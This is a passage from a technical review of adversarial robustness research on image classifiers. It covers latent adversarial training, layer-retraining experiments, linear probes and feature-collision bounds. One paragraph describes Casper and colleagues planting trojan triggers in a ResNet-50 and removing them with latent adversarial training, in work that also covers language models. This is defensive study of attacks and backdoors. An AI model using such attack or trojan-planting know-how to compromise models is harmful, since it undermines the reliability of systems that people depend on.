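This choice of budget has two drawbacks. If a network's early layers amplify perturbations strongly, later layers get a larger budget, so a low $A_i$ can reflect amplification before layer $i$ as well as fragility after it. The budget also lets the attacker move every feature as far as the input attack moved the most affected one. These permitted changes form a box around $h_i(x)$, and most displacements that an image can cause would lie in a small part of it.

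If the box is large enough to contain every displacement that permitted images can cause, then under a perfect attack $g_i$ can't have higher robust accuracy than the whole network, because any image that fools the network gives a point in the box that fools $g_i$. This guarantee isn't exact here, since the budget is an average and Kumari and colleagues don't state the constant of proportionality. Still, the test's design alone leads to some loss of accuracy at the hidden layers, so the size of the loss and its variation with depth are more informative than its presence.

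In the adversarially trained networks, $g_i$ was less robust than the whole network on every dataset tested. Its accuracy generally fell with depth, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers. Kumari and colleagues also estimated Lipschitz constants by adding noise to real inputs. Adversarial training lowered the whole network's constant but had no consistent effect on those of the $g_i$.

A network can be robust while $g_i$ is fragile. Making both $h_i$ and $g_i$ robust is enough to make the network robust, by the product bound on Lipschitz constants, but Kumari and colleagues note that it is not always necessary. The early layers may keep displacements small, or direct them away from the directions in which $g_i$ is fragile.

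### Latent Adversarial Training, step by step

They nevertheless expected that strengthening $g_i$ would strengthen the whole network. Their method, Latent Adversarial Training ("latent" here means hidden), fine-tunes a network that has already had adversarial training. The experimenter chooses one layer $m$, and the trainer then repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Attack the images with PGD, within the usual image budget, and compute the classification loss on the perturbed images, $J_{\text{adv}}$.
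2. Run the clean images through the first $m$ layers to get $h_m(x)$.
3. Set the feature budget $\epsilon_m$ from the displacement that attacks on the images cause at layer $m$.
4. Attack the clean features with PGD within that budget, which gives a perturbation $\delta_m$.
5. Run $h_m(x) + \delta_m$ through the remaining layers and compute the classification loss, $J_{\text{latent}}$.
6. Combine the two losses and update the weights to lower the result:

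$$J = \omega\, J_{\text{adv}} + (1-\omega)\, J_{\text{latent}}$$

The first loss keeps the network robust to perturbed images, while the second trains it on perturbed features. Each step of the hidden attack takes less computation than a step of the image attack, since gradients are only computed back to layer $m$. But training uses both attacks, so each batch takes longer than in ordinary adversarial training. Total computation stays low because fine-tuning takes only one pass through the training data for SVHN (photographed house numbers), two for CIFAR-10, MNIST and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes), and five for CIFAR-100.

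On CIFAR-10, $\omega = 0.2$ worked best, which by this formula gives the hidden loss four times the weight of the image loss. Kumari and colleagues report that robustness rises with $\omega$ and then levels off. This pattern can't hold up to $\omega = 1$, because the hidden loss then disappears, leaving only ordinary adversarial training, which is their weaker baseline.

### What the fine-tuning gained

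Kumari and colleagues compared their method with two controls. One continued ordinary adversarial training, to check that the gain didn't come from the additional training. The other followed their method but replaced the hidden attack with random Gaussian noise, to check that the direction of the perturbation mattered. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. PGD took 10 steps on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, 40 on MNIST and 8 on Restricted ImageNet.

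| Dataset | Under PGD: more adversarial training | Under PGD: random feature noise | Under PGD: Latent Adversarial Training | Clean: more adversarial training | Clean: Latent Adversarial Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 46.99% | 53.84% | 87.27% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 22.44% | 27.03% | 60.38% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | 54.58% | 54.69% | 60.23% | 91.88% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.52% | 18.81% | 22.00% | 91.83% | 89.86% |
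| MNIST | 93.75% | 93.59% | 94.21% | 98.40% | 98.38% |

Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on four datasets and by about half a point on MNIST, which had little room for improvement. Random noise barely changed it except on Restricted ImageNet, where the gain was 1.3 points, compared with 4.5 for the hidden attack. So the gains mostly depend on pushing the features in harmful directions. Clean accuracy rose slightly on the two CIFAR datasets but fell on the other three, by nearly two points on Restricted ImageNet.

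The strength of the hidden attack also mattered. Replacing PGD at the hidden layer with a single-step attack left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 48.83%, less than two points above the baseline. An $\ell_2$ version of PGD reached 53.46%, about the same as the $\ell_\infty$ version.

The figures in the table come from the best-performing layer for each dataset: layer 11 for CIFAR-10, 10 for SVHN, 7 for CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet, and 2 for MNIST. These numbers count evenly spaced points in the network, so layer 11 isn't the network's eleventh layer. If the best layer was chosen by its score on the test images, the results look slightly better than they should. On CIFAR-10 the effect is probably small, because picking layer 5, 7, 9 or 11 at random at each training step gave 53.50%, almost the same as always using layer 11.

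That result also weakens the case for locating the most fragile layer before training, though there is some evidence for doing so. When Kumari and colleagues fixed one layer at a time on CIFAR-10, the benefit grew with depth and then shrank in the last layers, which they attributed to the similar pattern in the fragility of $g_i$. The match is suggestive, but it comes from one dataset, and the random choice shows that the exact layer mattered little among those four.

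### What survived AutoAttack

The original tests offered some protection against gradient masking because they included attacks transferred from another network and two attacks that estimate gradients from the network's outputs. The fine-tuned network also did better than the baseline under these attacks. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the released CIFAR-10 network and measured a robust accuracy of 49.12%, compared with the 53.04% that Kumari and colleagues had reported under 100-step PGD.

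The remaining gain depends on the baseline. Croce and Hein didn't test the network that Kumari and colleagues had fine-tuned with ordinary adversarial training. The closest substitute they tested is the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy.

| Test by Croce and Hein | Mądry and colleagues | Latent Adversarial Training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
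| No attack | 87.14% | 87.80% | 0.66 |
| PGD with momentum, cross-entropy loss | 44.81% | 51.65% | 6.84 |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 58.20% | 5.10 |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 49.12% | 5.08 |

The lead under PGD is almost identical to the one in the original paper, so the substitute seems reasonable. About three-quarters of that lead remained under AutoAttack. The lead under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is good evidence that most of the improvement was real. Latent Adversarial Training also adds nothing to the network that could block a gradient at test time, so an adaptive attacker has less to work around than with defences that insert a special operator.

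The five-point gain over that baseline was not exceptional. In RobustBench's late-2020 ranking, the network stood one place below a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary adversarial training, which had 87.03% clean and 49.25% robust accuracy. The ResNet-50 reached this with a different architecture and training set-up, without perturbing its hidden layers. These comparisons didn't include a ResNet-50 trained with the hidden attack, so they don't show whether combining the two improvements would increase robustness further.

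### Features that no permitted image can produce

There is a more basic objection to measuring or training robustness this way. An attacker who can change only the image can reach only the features

$$S_i(x) = \{\,h_i(x') : \|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon\,\}$$

The hidden attack searches the whole box around $h_i(x)$. It may find a point that makes $g_i$ fail but lies outside $S_i(x)$, in which case no permitted image can cause that failure. Most of the box could lie outside $S_i(x)$. In the architecture that Kumari and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the first group of blocks turns 3,072 colour values into 163,840 features. The set of features that images can produce there has at most 3,072 dimensions, while the box has 163,840.

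Kumari and colleagues presented their Latent Attack as a new attack, but it also tests whether the weaknesses can be reached from the input. It alternates between finding perturbed features that fool $g_i$ and searching for a permitted image whose features come as close as possible to them. If attackers could easily exploit the fragile layers, it should do much better than ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10 it left the adversarially trained network with 47.46% accuracy, against 47.41% under PGD. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 22.87% and 23.01%. The difference was clear only on MNIST, with 90.78% against 92.52%. The attack also worked best from layers 1 and 2, although $g_i$ was generally weaker at deeper layers. These results give little reason to think attackers can use the deeper weaknesses, but they don't prove that attackers can't, because the search for a matching image may have failed for other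 reasons.

A similar problem arises in certified training, which aims for a mathematical guarantee of robustness. The trainer computes a region that is certain to contain all the features permitted images can produce, and usually many others. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that strong hidden adversarial examples were easy to find when this region was loose. Training against them didn't guarantee a tighter region, so the method also lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole region.

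Training against unreachable features can still help with reachable ones, because if $g_i$ is robust to every point in a box that contains $S_i(x)$, the network is robust to every permitted image. This requirement is stricter than necessary, which may explain some of the clean accuracy lost on Restricted ImageNet.

Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, give a more specific reason. They perturb each chosen layer $k$ with a single step of size $\eta_k$ along the sign of its gradient. To a first approximation, this raises the loss by

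$$\sum_k \eta_k\, \|\nabla_{h_k(x)} L\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. Training on the perturbed features therefore penalises large feature gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient at the image is the feature gradient multiplied by the transposed Jacobian of the earlier layers. Smaller feature gradients thus mean a smaller image gradient, unless those layers start to amplify more. None of this requires the perturbed features to be reachable.

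Park and Lee argue that smaller gradients should also make the loss closer to linear around each image, though their argument relies on a rough approximation of the loss's curvature. This matters for adversarial training with single-step attacks, which takes little compute but relies on a linear estimate of the loss. When the estimate is poor, the network can suddenly lose its robustness to stronger attacks during training, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

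Park and Lee's method perturbs the image and two hidden layers together, and takes about as long as single-step training because one backward pass supplies all the gradients. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they report higher robust accuracy than most other fast methods, under both AutoAttack and a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Kumari and colleagues had gained little from single-step hidden attacks, but they fine-tuned one hidden layer of a network that PGD had already made robust. Park and Lee were trying to avoid using PGD in training.

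In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) treat unreachable features as an advantage. Developers can't search every possible input, so they miss some failures. An attack on a hidden layer may trigger the same faulty computation without anyone finding the input that causes it. To keep the search away from irrelevant features, Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed values to the range of unperturbed values in the current batch. After a ReLU, for example, this prevents negative features, which no image could produce. It doesn't exclude impossible combinations of individually plausible values.

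They tested the idea on image classifiers as well as language models. For ImageNet, they first planted eight trojans, hidden triggers that make the network give a chosen wrong answer, in a ResNet-50. They then fine-tuned it on clean data with attacks on the images, attacks on hidden features, or random feature perturbations of the same size as the feature attacks. They evaluated the networks on the trojans and on 18 kinds of attack not used in any of the training, leaving out PGD and the fast gradient sign method. Training with attacks on hidden features gave the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness, both to the trojans and to the unfamiliar attacks. Training with attacks on images made most versions of the network more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than before.

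These results concern a different kind of robustness from accuracy under a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget, so they don't add to the CIFAR-10 gains. Casper and colleagues tried attacking several layers and kept the one that gave the best clean and robust performance, which in the ResNet-50 was the output of the last residual block. After that block the network only averages the features and applies one linear layer, so the improvement can't have come from repairing many fragile layers after the attacked one. Much of it probably came from changes to the layers before it.

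## Which layers adversarial training has to change

Finding the layer behind which a network is fragile doesn't settle which weights need to change. A more direct test lets adversarial training change only part of the network:

1. Train the whole network, with either ordinary or adversarial training.
2. Cut it in two and freeze the weights on one side.
3. Reinitialise the other side, which means replacing its weights with random starting values.
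4. Retrain that side with the other kind of training.
5. Attack the recombined network and measure its robust accuracy.

If adversarially retraining only the early layers makes an ordinary network robust, changing those layers was enough. The reverse test is to retrain the early layers of a robust network in the ordinary way. If this makes the network fragile, its robustness depended on the weights that the retraining replaced.

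### Six modules and three datasets

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) ran this test in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* to see whether a network could be made robust by reusing its early layers and retraining the late ones, as engineers often do to adapt a network to a new task. If this worked, researchers could compute the early features once and study attacks on those features alone.

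They used two VGG networks and two ResNets, and cut each into six modules at the points where it reduces feature resolution. For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet with large photographs), they trained with seven-step PGD and a budget of 8/255. During adversarial retraining, half of each batch was clean images. They tested with 200-step PGD and no stronger attacks, because they cared more about comparing layers than about the exact accuracies.

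On CIFAR-10, the networks were robust only if the early modules had gone through adversarial training, either at the start or during retraining. Adversarially retraining only the late modules did not make a network robust. Ordinary retraining of just the first two modules removed a robust network's robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. Siddiqui and Breuel also tried every combination of modules in ResNet-18 and found none that made the network robust without including the early modules.

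They then moved the cut through ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer brought the largest gain, but no single layer was decisive, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers.

The late modules mattered more on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet dataset, the middle modules also mattered a lot, although retraining that left out the first two modules still gave poor robustness. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that the early modules contain too few of the network's weights to provide robustness on such a large dataset. But the ImageNet experiment also used a different method, so the shift can't be attributed to the dataset alone. It used single-step adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 on one ResNet-50, with no clean images during retraining. The Imagenette result is better evidence that image size matters, because its training settings matched those for CIFAR-10.

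These results don't fit the paper's conclusion that retraining only the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness, because it wasn't sufficient on ImageNet.

### Resetting one layer

Siddiqui and Breuel also reset individual layers of trained ResNet-50 networks to untrained weights, a test that Zhang, Bengio and Singer introduced in 2019. Resetting an early layer damaged an adversarially trained network much more than an ordinary one. They took this as a sign that adversarial training changes these layers substantially. Resetting an early layer of an ordinary network tended to raise its accuracy under attack.

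Some of that rise may not reflect robustness. A CIFAR-10 network that gives every image the same label is right 10% of the time, and no attack can lower this. An undefended network starts near 0% under attack, so training that makes it ignore its input can raise its score. In one clear case, Bakiskan and colleagues adversarially retrained only the second convolutional layer of an ordinary VGG network. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 9.70%, but clean accuracy fell to 10.68%.

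Siddiqui and Breuel also plotted the features of clean and perturbed images in two dimensions. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the two sets already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, they matched closely at every block. This is consistent with the failure starting in the early layers, but perturbed images already differ from clean ones at the input, so some difference after the first block is unavoidable.

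### Four ways to mix the training

Bakiskan and colleagues ran a more detailed version of the retraining test on CIFAR-10, with one VGG network and one ResNet. They labelled each experiment with a four-character code, in which the first two characters describe the layers before the cut and the last two describe the layers after it. In each pair, the letter is A for adversarial training or N for ordinary ("natural") training. The digit is 1 if that part kept its weights from the initial training and 2 if it was new.

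In A1N2, the whole network first gets adversarial training. The experimenter then freezes the early layers, reinitialises the late ones and retrains them on clean images. A2N1 also ends with adversarially trained early layers and ordinary late ones, but it starts from an ordinary network and retrains the early layers adversarially.

Retraining can change a network even if the kind of training stays the same. To separate this effect from that of the adversarial examples, the experiments included controls such as A1A2, which reinitialises the late layers and gives them adversarial training again. The frozen layers still updated the running averages they use to rescale their features, because perturbed images shift these averages and holding them constant would have hampered the retraining.

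Training used ten steps of PGD and testing used 100, both with a budget of 8/255. The ResNet has 20 convolutional layers, including those on its shortcuts, and a final linear layer. With adversarial training throughout, its robust accuracy was 48.38%. The table gives its robust accuracy at five of the cuts.

| Convolutional layers before the cut | A1N2 | A2N1 | N1A2 | N2A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
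| 1 | 0.00% | 9.33% | 47.11% | 13.87% |
| 5 | 1.43% | 13.58% | 43.10% | 0.21% |
| 10 | 12.47% | 29.83% | 17.45% | 0.00% |
| 15 | 29.34% | 45.81% | did not learn | 0.05% |
| 20 | 45.05% | 49.08% | did not learn | 0.00% |

### Why the loss fell before accuracy rose

Bakiskan and colleagues concluded that early layers matter more, based mainly on the loss under attack. In A1N2, this loss fell as more early layers kept their adversarial training. The fall was steepest at first and close to exponential. The loss was 38.1 with no adversarially trained layers, 19.8 with five, and 1.6 with all of them. The first five convolutional layers, about a quarter of the network, accounted for half of the fall.

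Robust accuracy rose only from 0% to 1.43% over the same five layers. Bakiskan and colleagues illustrate the difference between accuracy and loss with a two-class example. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.49 and one that gives it 0.01 are both wrong, so both have 0% accuracy, but their cross-entropy losses are about 0.71 and 4.6. Accuracy improves only when the correct class becomes the most probable, while the loss also falls when a network becomes less confident in a wrong answer.

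They argue that the loss is the better measure when accuracy is near zero, since the attack tries to raise it. That is reasonable for detecting small changes, but a loss of 19.8 is still very poor, since giving each of the ten classes an equal probability would result in a loss of 2.3. A1N2 came close to that level only when every layer except the last had kept its adversarial training.

The loss also depends on the scale of the class scores. When a network is confidently wrong, halving all its scores roughly halves the loss without changing any answers. In the N1N2 controls, which never had adversarial training, the loss ranged from 35.9 to 58.0 depending on the cut, while robust accuracy was 0% at every cut, so differences of this size can arise without any change in robustness.

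In the same experiment, the later layers contributed more to accuracy. Accuracy was 12.47% when only the first ten convolutional layers kept their adversarial training, and rose another 36 points when the remaining eleven layers kept theirs too. The loss curve therefore supports a narrower claim than the headline one. Adversarially trained early layers make the network much less confident in its wrong answers, but correct very few of them on their own.

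### Breaking robustness and building it

The order of training mattered as much as the position of the layers. N1A2 and N2A1 both produce a network with normally trained early layers and adversarially trained late layers, but they train the layers in a different order. With the cut after five convolutional layers, N1A2 had a robust accuracy of 43.10% and N2A1 had 0.21%.

The part trained last can adapt to the frozen part. In N1A2, the late layers train on attacks against the whole network, so they can learn to handle whatever the ordinary early layers do to a perturbation. In N2A1, the early layers train only on clean images, and nothing in this training preserves the network's earlier robustness. Layers that were adversarially trained in one network therefore do not necessarily make another network robust.

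The 43.10% result also contradicts the claim that the early layers have to change. The matching control, A1A2, had 47.53%, so keeping the first five convolutional layers as ordinary training had left them lowered the result by about four points. These layers make up Siddiqui and Breuel's first two modules in ResNet-18. The two groups used different training setups (300 passes through the data with one optimiser, against 80 with another), which may explain part of the disagreement.

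Retraining only the first few layers was not sufficient either. Adversarially retraining the first five layers of an ordinary network, A2N1, gave 13.58% robust accuracy and only 16.98% clean accuracy. With seven layers, where Siddiqui and Breuel's gains had levelled off, robust accuracy was 20.95%, and it was still rising well beyond that point. The individual figures are noisy, though, as two neighbouring cuts in the same experiment gave 21.76% and 9.77%.

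Adversarially retraining the early half of the network (the first ten convolutional layers) gave 29.83% accuracy under attack, against 17.45% for the late half. But retraining the late half gave higher clean accuracy, at 72.48% against 51.95%. When the first twelve layers were frozen after ordinary training, adversarially training the rest gave accuracy no better than random guessing. Bakiskan and colleagues think the perturbation had grown too large by that depth for the remaining layers to learn from, which would fit their measurements of relative displacement.

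The evidence for the importance of early layers is stronger in tests of which layers can destroy robustness. Ordinary retraining of only the first convolutional layer in a robust ResNet reduced its robust accuracy from about 48% to 14.09%. Retraining only the last convolutional layer reduced it to 39.17%, and retraining only the final linear layer reduced it to 45.05%. In VGG, the second convolutional layer had the largest effect, with robust accuracy falling from about 42% to 2.14%. Importance declined with depth in both networks, though not smoothly. Accuracy in these tests is far enough from zero to be a useful measure.

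One badly trained early layer could ruin a robust network. In the reverse experiment, adversarially retraining any single layer of an ordinary network, early or late, never produced useful robustness.

### Repairing activations instead of weights

Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) also report that early layers are the best place to intervene, but their method, *DeepProv*, does not change the weights. *DeepProv* records a network's activations on clean and attacked inputs, then looks for units that behave differently under attack. When the network runs, *DeepProv* moves these units' activations to values typical of clean inputs, or sets them to zero if the units were active only under attack.

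According to the paper, repairing a single layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55 percentage points on average, and repairing early layers could be far more effective than repairing late ones. The results for individual networks are less uniform. Two of the datasets, Cuckoo and Ember, contain features of Windows programs for malware detection. The attacks in this table are PGD for the image datasets and changes to the program features for these two.

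| Network | No repair | Layer 0 repaired | Best other layer repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | 3.50% | 65.80% | 11.70% (layer 2) |
| Cuckoo, dense | 52.58% | 87.85% | 57.61% (layer 1) |
| Ember, dense | 0.05% | 77.16% | 57.21% (layers 2 and 3) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 3.96% | 15.36% | 29.26% (layer 5) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 7.15% | 11.10% | 60.73% (layer 3) |

Repairing the first layer worked best only in the three dense networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. In the MNIST network, "layer 0" is the image flattened into a list of 784 pixel values, so repairing it means editing the input before the network computes anything. In ResNet-18, the largest gains under PGD and the single-step attack came from layers 3 and 4, the middle blocks in a list numbered 0 to 6.

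The tests are also weak evidence of robustness. The image attacks had budgets of up to 0.3, more than nine times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18, the repairs alone had less effect, so Ben Hmida and colleagues added a detector that applied them only to suspicious inputs. They report no adaptive attack on the repairs or the detector. Repairs designed for one attack didn't always help against others. On MNIST, repairs based on a version of Auto-PGD raised accuracy under that attack to 62.84%, but left it at 6.19% under ordinary PGD.

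### Early layers and ordinary image damage

More recent work has examined early layers under natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and changes in contrast. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, compared early layers at different points in ordinary training. The features of clean and corrupted images were most alike early in training and drifted apart as training continued. When the researchers froze early layers from different stages of training and retrained the rest of the network, layers from earlier stages gave a flatter loss around perturbed inputs.

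Their remedy was to stop changing the early layers partway through training. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, this raised accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%. Restoring the early layers to a previous state and then training them slowly gave 43.1%. No attacker chooses these corruptions, so the results don't carry over to adversarial perturbations. But they show that an early layer can be important for robustness because training should leave it unchanged.

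### Why the repaired layer may not be the faulty one

Even a clean result from the retraining test would show only where a repair can work. Take an invented network that receives two numbers: $u$, which is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and $v$, which is normally close to zero. Its first layer passes both on unchanged. The second computes

$$u + 100v$$

and the network predicts the class from the sign. An attacker who can change each number by 0.1 can move the score by about 10 and reverse the answer. The weight of 100 in the second layer is what makes this possible.

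If an experimenter freezes the second layer and retrains the first, the first can learn to set $v$ to zero. The score is then just $u$, and a change of 0.1 can't reverse its sign. Changing the first layer is therefore enough, although the large weight is in the second. Retraining only the second layer would work equally well, by reducing that weight to zero. A researcher who tried only one of these experiments could easily identify the wrong layer as the source of the problem.

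A failed repair is also inconclusive. N1A2's collapse to random guessing shows only that this training run found no useful weights for the late layers, and such weights may still exist. Adversarial training can get stuck at random guessing because giving every class the same probability keeps the loss at 2.3 under any attack, which is lower than the loss of a network that attackers can make confidently wrong.

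Experiments that join parts of robust and ordinary networks have a similar weakness, since the result depends on how the parts are joined. Balogh and Jelasity (2023) joined them with a small trained layer and found the two kinds of network functionally similar, according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025). The later paper used a stricter matching method and found differences between robust and ordinary networks.

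## How deep into the network the correct class survives

Retraining and stitching experiments change the network they study. Another approach is to leave the network unchanged, give it a perturbed image, and check at each layer whether the activations still identify the correct class. If a perturbed image of a frog produces activations typical of frog images at layer 40 but of truck images at layer 50, the class they indicate changed somewhere between those layers.

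The usual tool for this is a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the network, collects the activations $h_i(x)$ for the training images, and trains a single linear layer to predict the class from them:

$$p_i(x) = \arg\max_k \,\big(V_i\, h_i(x) + b_i\big)_k$$

Training changes only $V_i$ and $b_i$. The probe is deliberately linear, so it succeeds only if the network has already mostly separated the classes by that layer. A more powerful classifier could extract the class from almost any activations, so its success would reveal little about the layer.

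### Attacks aimed at the output

*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that perturbed images keep most of their original character until very late in a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes an experiment with the same set-up in more detail. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a probe at every layer, then attacked the full classifier on 128 images with a budget of 8/255, steering each image towards a chosen wrong class. On clean images, the probes became more accurate with depth. On perturbed images, their accuracy was only slightly lower, except at the last few layers. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in those layers.

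The workshop paper takes such results as a sign that networks have more robust internal representations than researchers had thought. But these attacks were designed only to change the output, and the gradient of the final loss doesn't reward PGD for fooling a probe halfway through the network. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the probes at layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53 directly, the accuracy of each attacked probe fell to zero, so none of these layers was robust in the usual sense.

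More surprisingly, attacks on early, middle or late probes mostly left the probes at the other two depths correct. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call this adversarial layer de-correlation.

A fooled probe doesn't prove that the class has disappeared. Later layers compute their activations from earlier ones. If an attack fools the probe at layer 10 but the probe at layer 43 is still right, the activations at layer 10 must still have contained the class, in a form that the layer-10 probe could no longer detect.

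*Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features* (2021) reports a less contained effect. Its attack also maximised the loss of a classifier trained on one intermediate layer, but the differences between clean and perturbed features grew in the deeper layers. The paper's explanation is that a network can't assemble correct high-level features from badly extracted low-level ones. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a displacement can grow without changing the class a probe predicts. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that damage at one layer generally stays there.

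Probes can also detect properties simpler than the class. In *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing*, Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues report preliminary work on CLIP, a model trained on images and text. They trained probes to detect colours and shapes in pictures of fruit and vegetables, then perturbed an image of a lemon until the classifier labelled it a tomato. At layer 11, the last of the image encoder, the "ovaloid" probe gradually switched off and the "sphere" probe switched on. The sphere probe didn't react at layers 0 and 6. When they perturbed a lemon image to be classified as a banana, the probe for "yellow", a colour the two fruits share, stayed the same at every layer they checked.

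This fits the late change in ResNet-152, but the evidence is weak. The sphere probe worked better at later layers even on clean images, so its lack of response at layer 0 may only mean that it was a poor detector there. Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues were also not fully confident that their probes measured the intended concepts.

### Displaced but still readable

These results are compatible with those of Siddiqui and Breuel, who found that clean and perturbed features already differed after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50. A layer's features can move a long way without crossing the boundary that a probe has learnt.

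Suppose a layer has two features. The first is 1 for frogs and −1 for trucks, and the second is close to 0 for every clean image. An attack on a frog moves the first feature to 0.8 and the second to 3. On a plot of the two features, the perturbed frogs would lie far from all the clean images. The second feature doesn't help classify clean images, so a probe trained on them would rely on the first and still classify the perturbed image as a frog. But if the rest of the network subtracts half the second feature from the first, the result is 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, and the network classifies the image as a truck.

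The two methods also treat positions in an image differently. Each point in Siddiqui and Breuel's plots represents the activations at a single position, with 100 positions sampled from each of 1,000 images. A probe uses the activations at all positions together, so it can identify the class even if many individual positions look unusual.

Siddiqui and Breuel concluded that perturbed images produce new, unfamiliar features rather than imitating those of clean images. The probe results fit this conclusion, since the middle probes gave the attacker's chosen class a low probability. Siddiqui and Breuel also wrote that the perturbed early features do not allow later layers to classify consistently. If this means that no classifier could use those features, the probe results contradict it. The failure is in the particular later layers that ordinary training produced.

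### When two images become the same

A probe's result depends on the attack and on the probe's own weaknesses. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, avoid this by asking when no classifier at all could recover the class. Take two images $u$ and $v$ of different classes. If small perturbations can give both images exactly the same activations at layer $i$, then everything after layer $i$ must treat them alike and will get at least one of them wrong. The smallest budget that allows such a collision is

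$$\epsilon^*_i(u,v) = \min_{h_i(\tilde u)\, =\, h_i(\tilde v)} \max\big(\|\tilde u - u\|,\ \|\tilde v - v\|\big)$$

At the input, a collision means perturbing $u$ and $v$ into the same image. The smallest budget that allows this is half the distance between them, with each image moved to the midpoint. A collision at a later layer never needs a larger budget.

Bhagoji and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of ReLUs. Let $u = (1, 4)$ and $v = (9, -5)$. Without the ReLUs, an attacker would need a budget of about 6.02, half the distance between the points, to make them coincide. With the ReLUs, a budget of 5 is enough. The attacker moves $u$ to $(4, 0)$ and $v$ to $(4, -5)$, and the ReLUs output $(4, 0)$ for both because they map both 0 and −5 to 0.

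Bhagoji and colleagues link every pair of images in a dataset that can collide within a given budget. From the resulting graph, they compute the lowest loss under attack that any classifier built on layer $i$ could achieve. PGD was poor at finding collisions, so they wrote a search algorithm that solves a series of simpler optimisation problems. The algorithm can miss collisions, in which case the true minimum loss is higher than the one they report.

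The experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), under $\ell_2$ budgets. In a fully connected network, the first linear layer raised the minimum loss, and the ReLU after it raised it considerably more. The second linear layer added little, while the second ReLU had a measurable effect, mainly in the ordinarily trained network. Adversarial training made the layers more robust, and narrowing them by a factor of two or four made them less robust.

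The first linear layer turns 784 pixel values into 300 numbers. An image can therefore change in at least 484 independent directions without affecting the layer's output. To cause a collision, the attacker only has to close the gap between two images in the directions the layer responds to.

The first convolutional layer, by contrast, didn't raise the minimum loss, because it has far more outputs than inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that networks would probably benefit if no layer reduced the effective dimension below that of the input. But expansion can't be sufficient, because attacks still defeat ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, whose early layers usually expand the image.

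The method misses such failures because it counts every injective layer, meaning one that never gives two different inputs the same output, as harmless. A layer could shrink the useful signal to a millionth of its size and enlarge everything else, and the method would not flag it, since a later layer could in principle reverse the change. Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, would eliminate the collisions that ReLU causes, but this change alone is unlikely to make a network robust.

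### A random projection in place of the later layers

Cullina returned to this problem with Yaowen Wang in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026). They point out that the earlier method attributes all vulnerability to layers that reduce dimension, so it provides no information about the individual layers of most convolutional networks. To evaluate a layer, they add a random linear projection after it that mixes its many features into a smaller set of numbers, and they look for collisions among these.

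The inputs from the earlier two-number example show why this helps. In that example, $u$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and $v$ is normally 0. One layer outputs $u$ and $v$ unchanged, and another outputs $u$ and $100v$. Both are injective, so the original method gives each a collision budget of 1 for a pair of inputs from opposite classes.

Adding a layer's two outputs projects them onto one number. For the first layer this gives $u + v$, and a collision at 0 needs an $\ell_2$ budget of about 0.71 for each input. For the second it gives $u + 100v$, and moving $v$ by 0.01 is enough. A random projection would use other weights but would usually give the same large difference between the layers. Unlike a well-chosen later layer, it can't reverse a layer's distortions, so a layer that exaggerates irrelevant differences scores badly.

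The experimenter now has to choose how many dimensions the projection keeps. If it keeps too many, collisions disappear and the original problem returns, but if it keeps very few, even a good layer will lose information that separates the classes. A score from this method therefore describes how well the layer's features survive a particular amount of random compression, which is related to how the real later layers behave but not identical to it.

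### Letting the layers vote

If an attack on the output leaves most layers' probes correct, a defender could classify the input by a vote among the probes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", combines this idea with two others.

The network receives four copies of each image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, scaled back up to the same size and stacked. Each copy has random noise, small shifts and slight changes in contrast and colour. Linear probes then turn the activations at many layers into class scores, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores.

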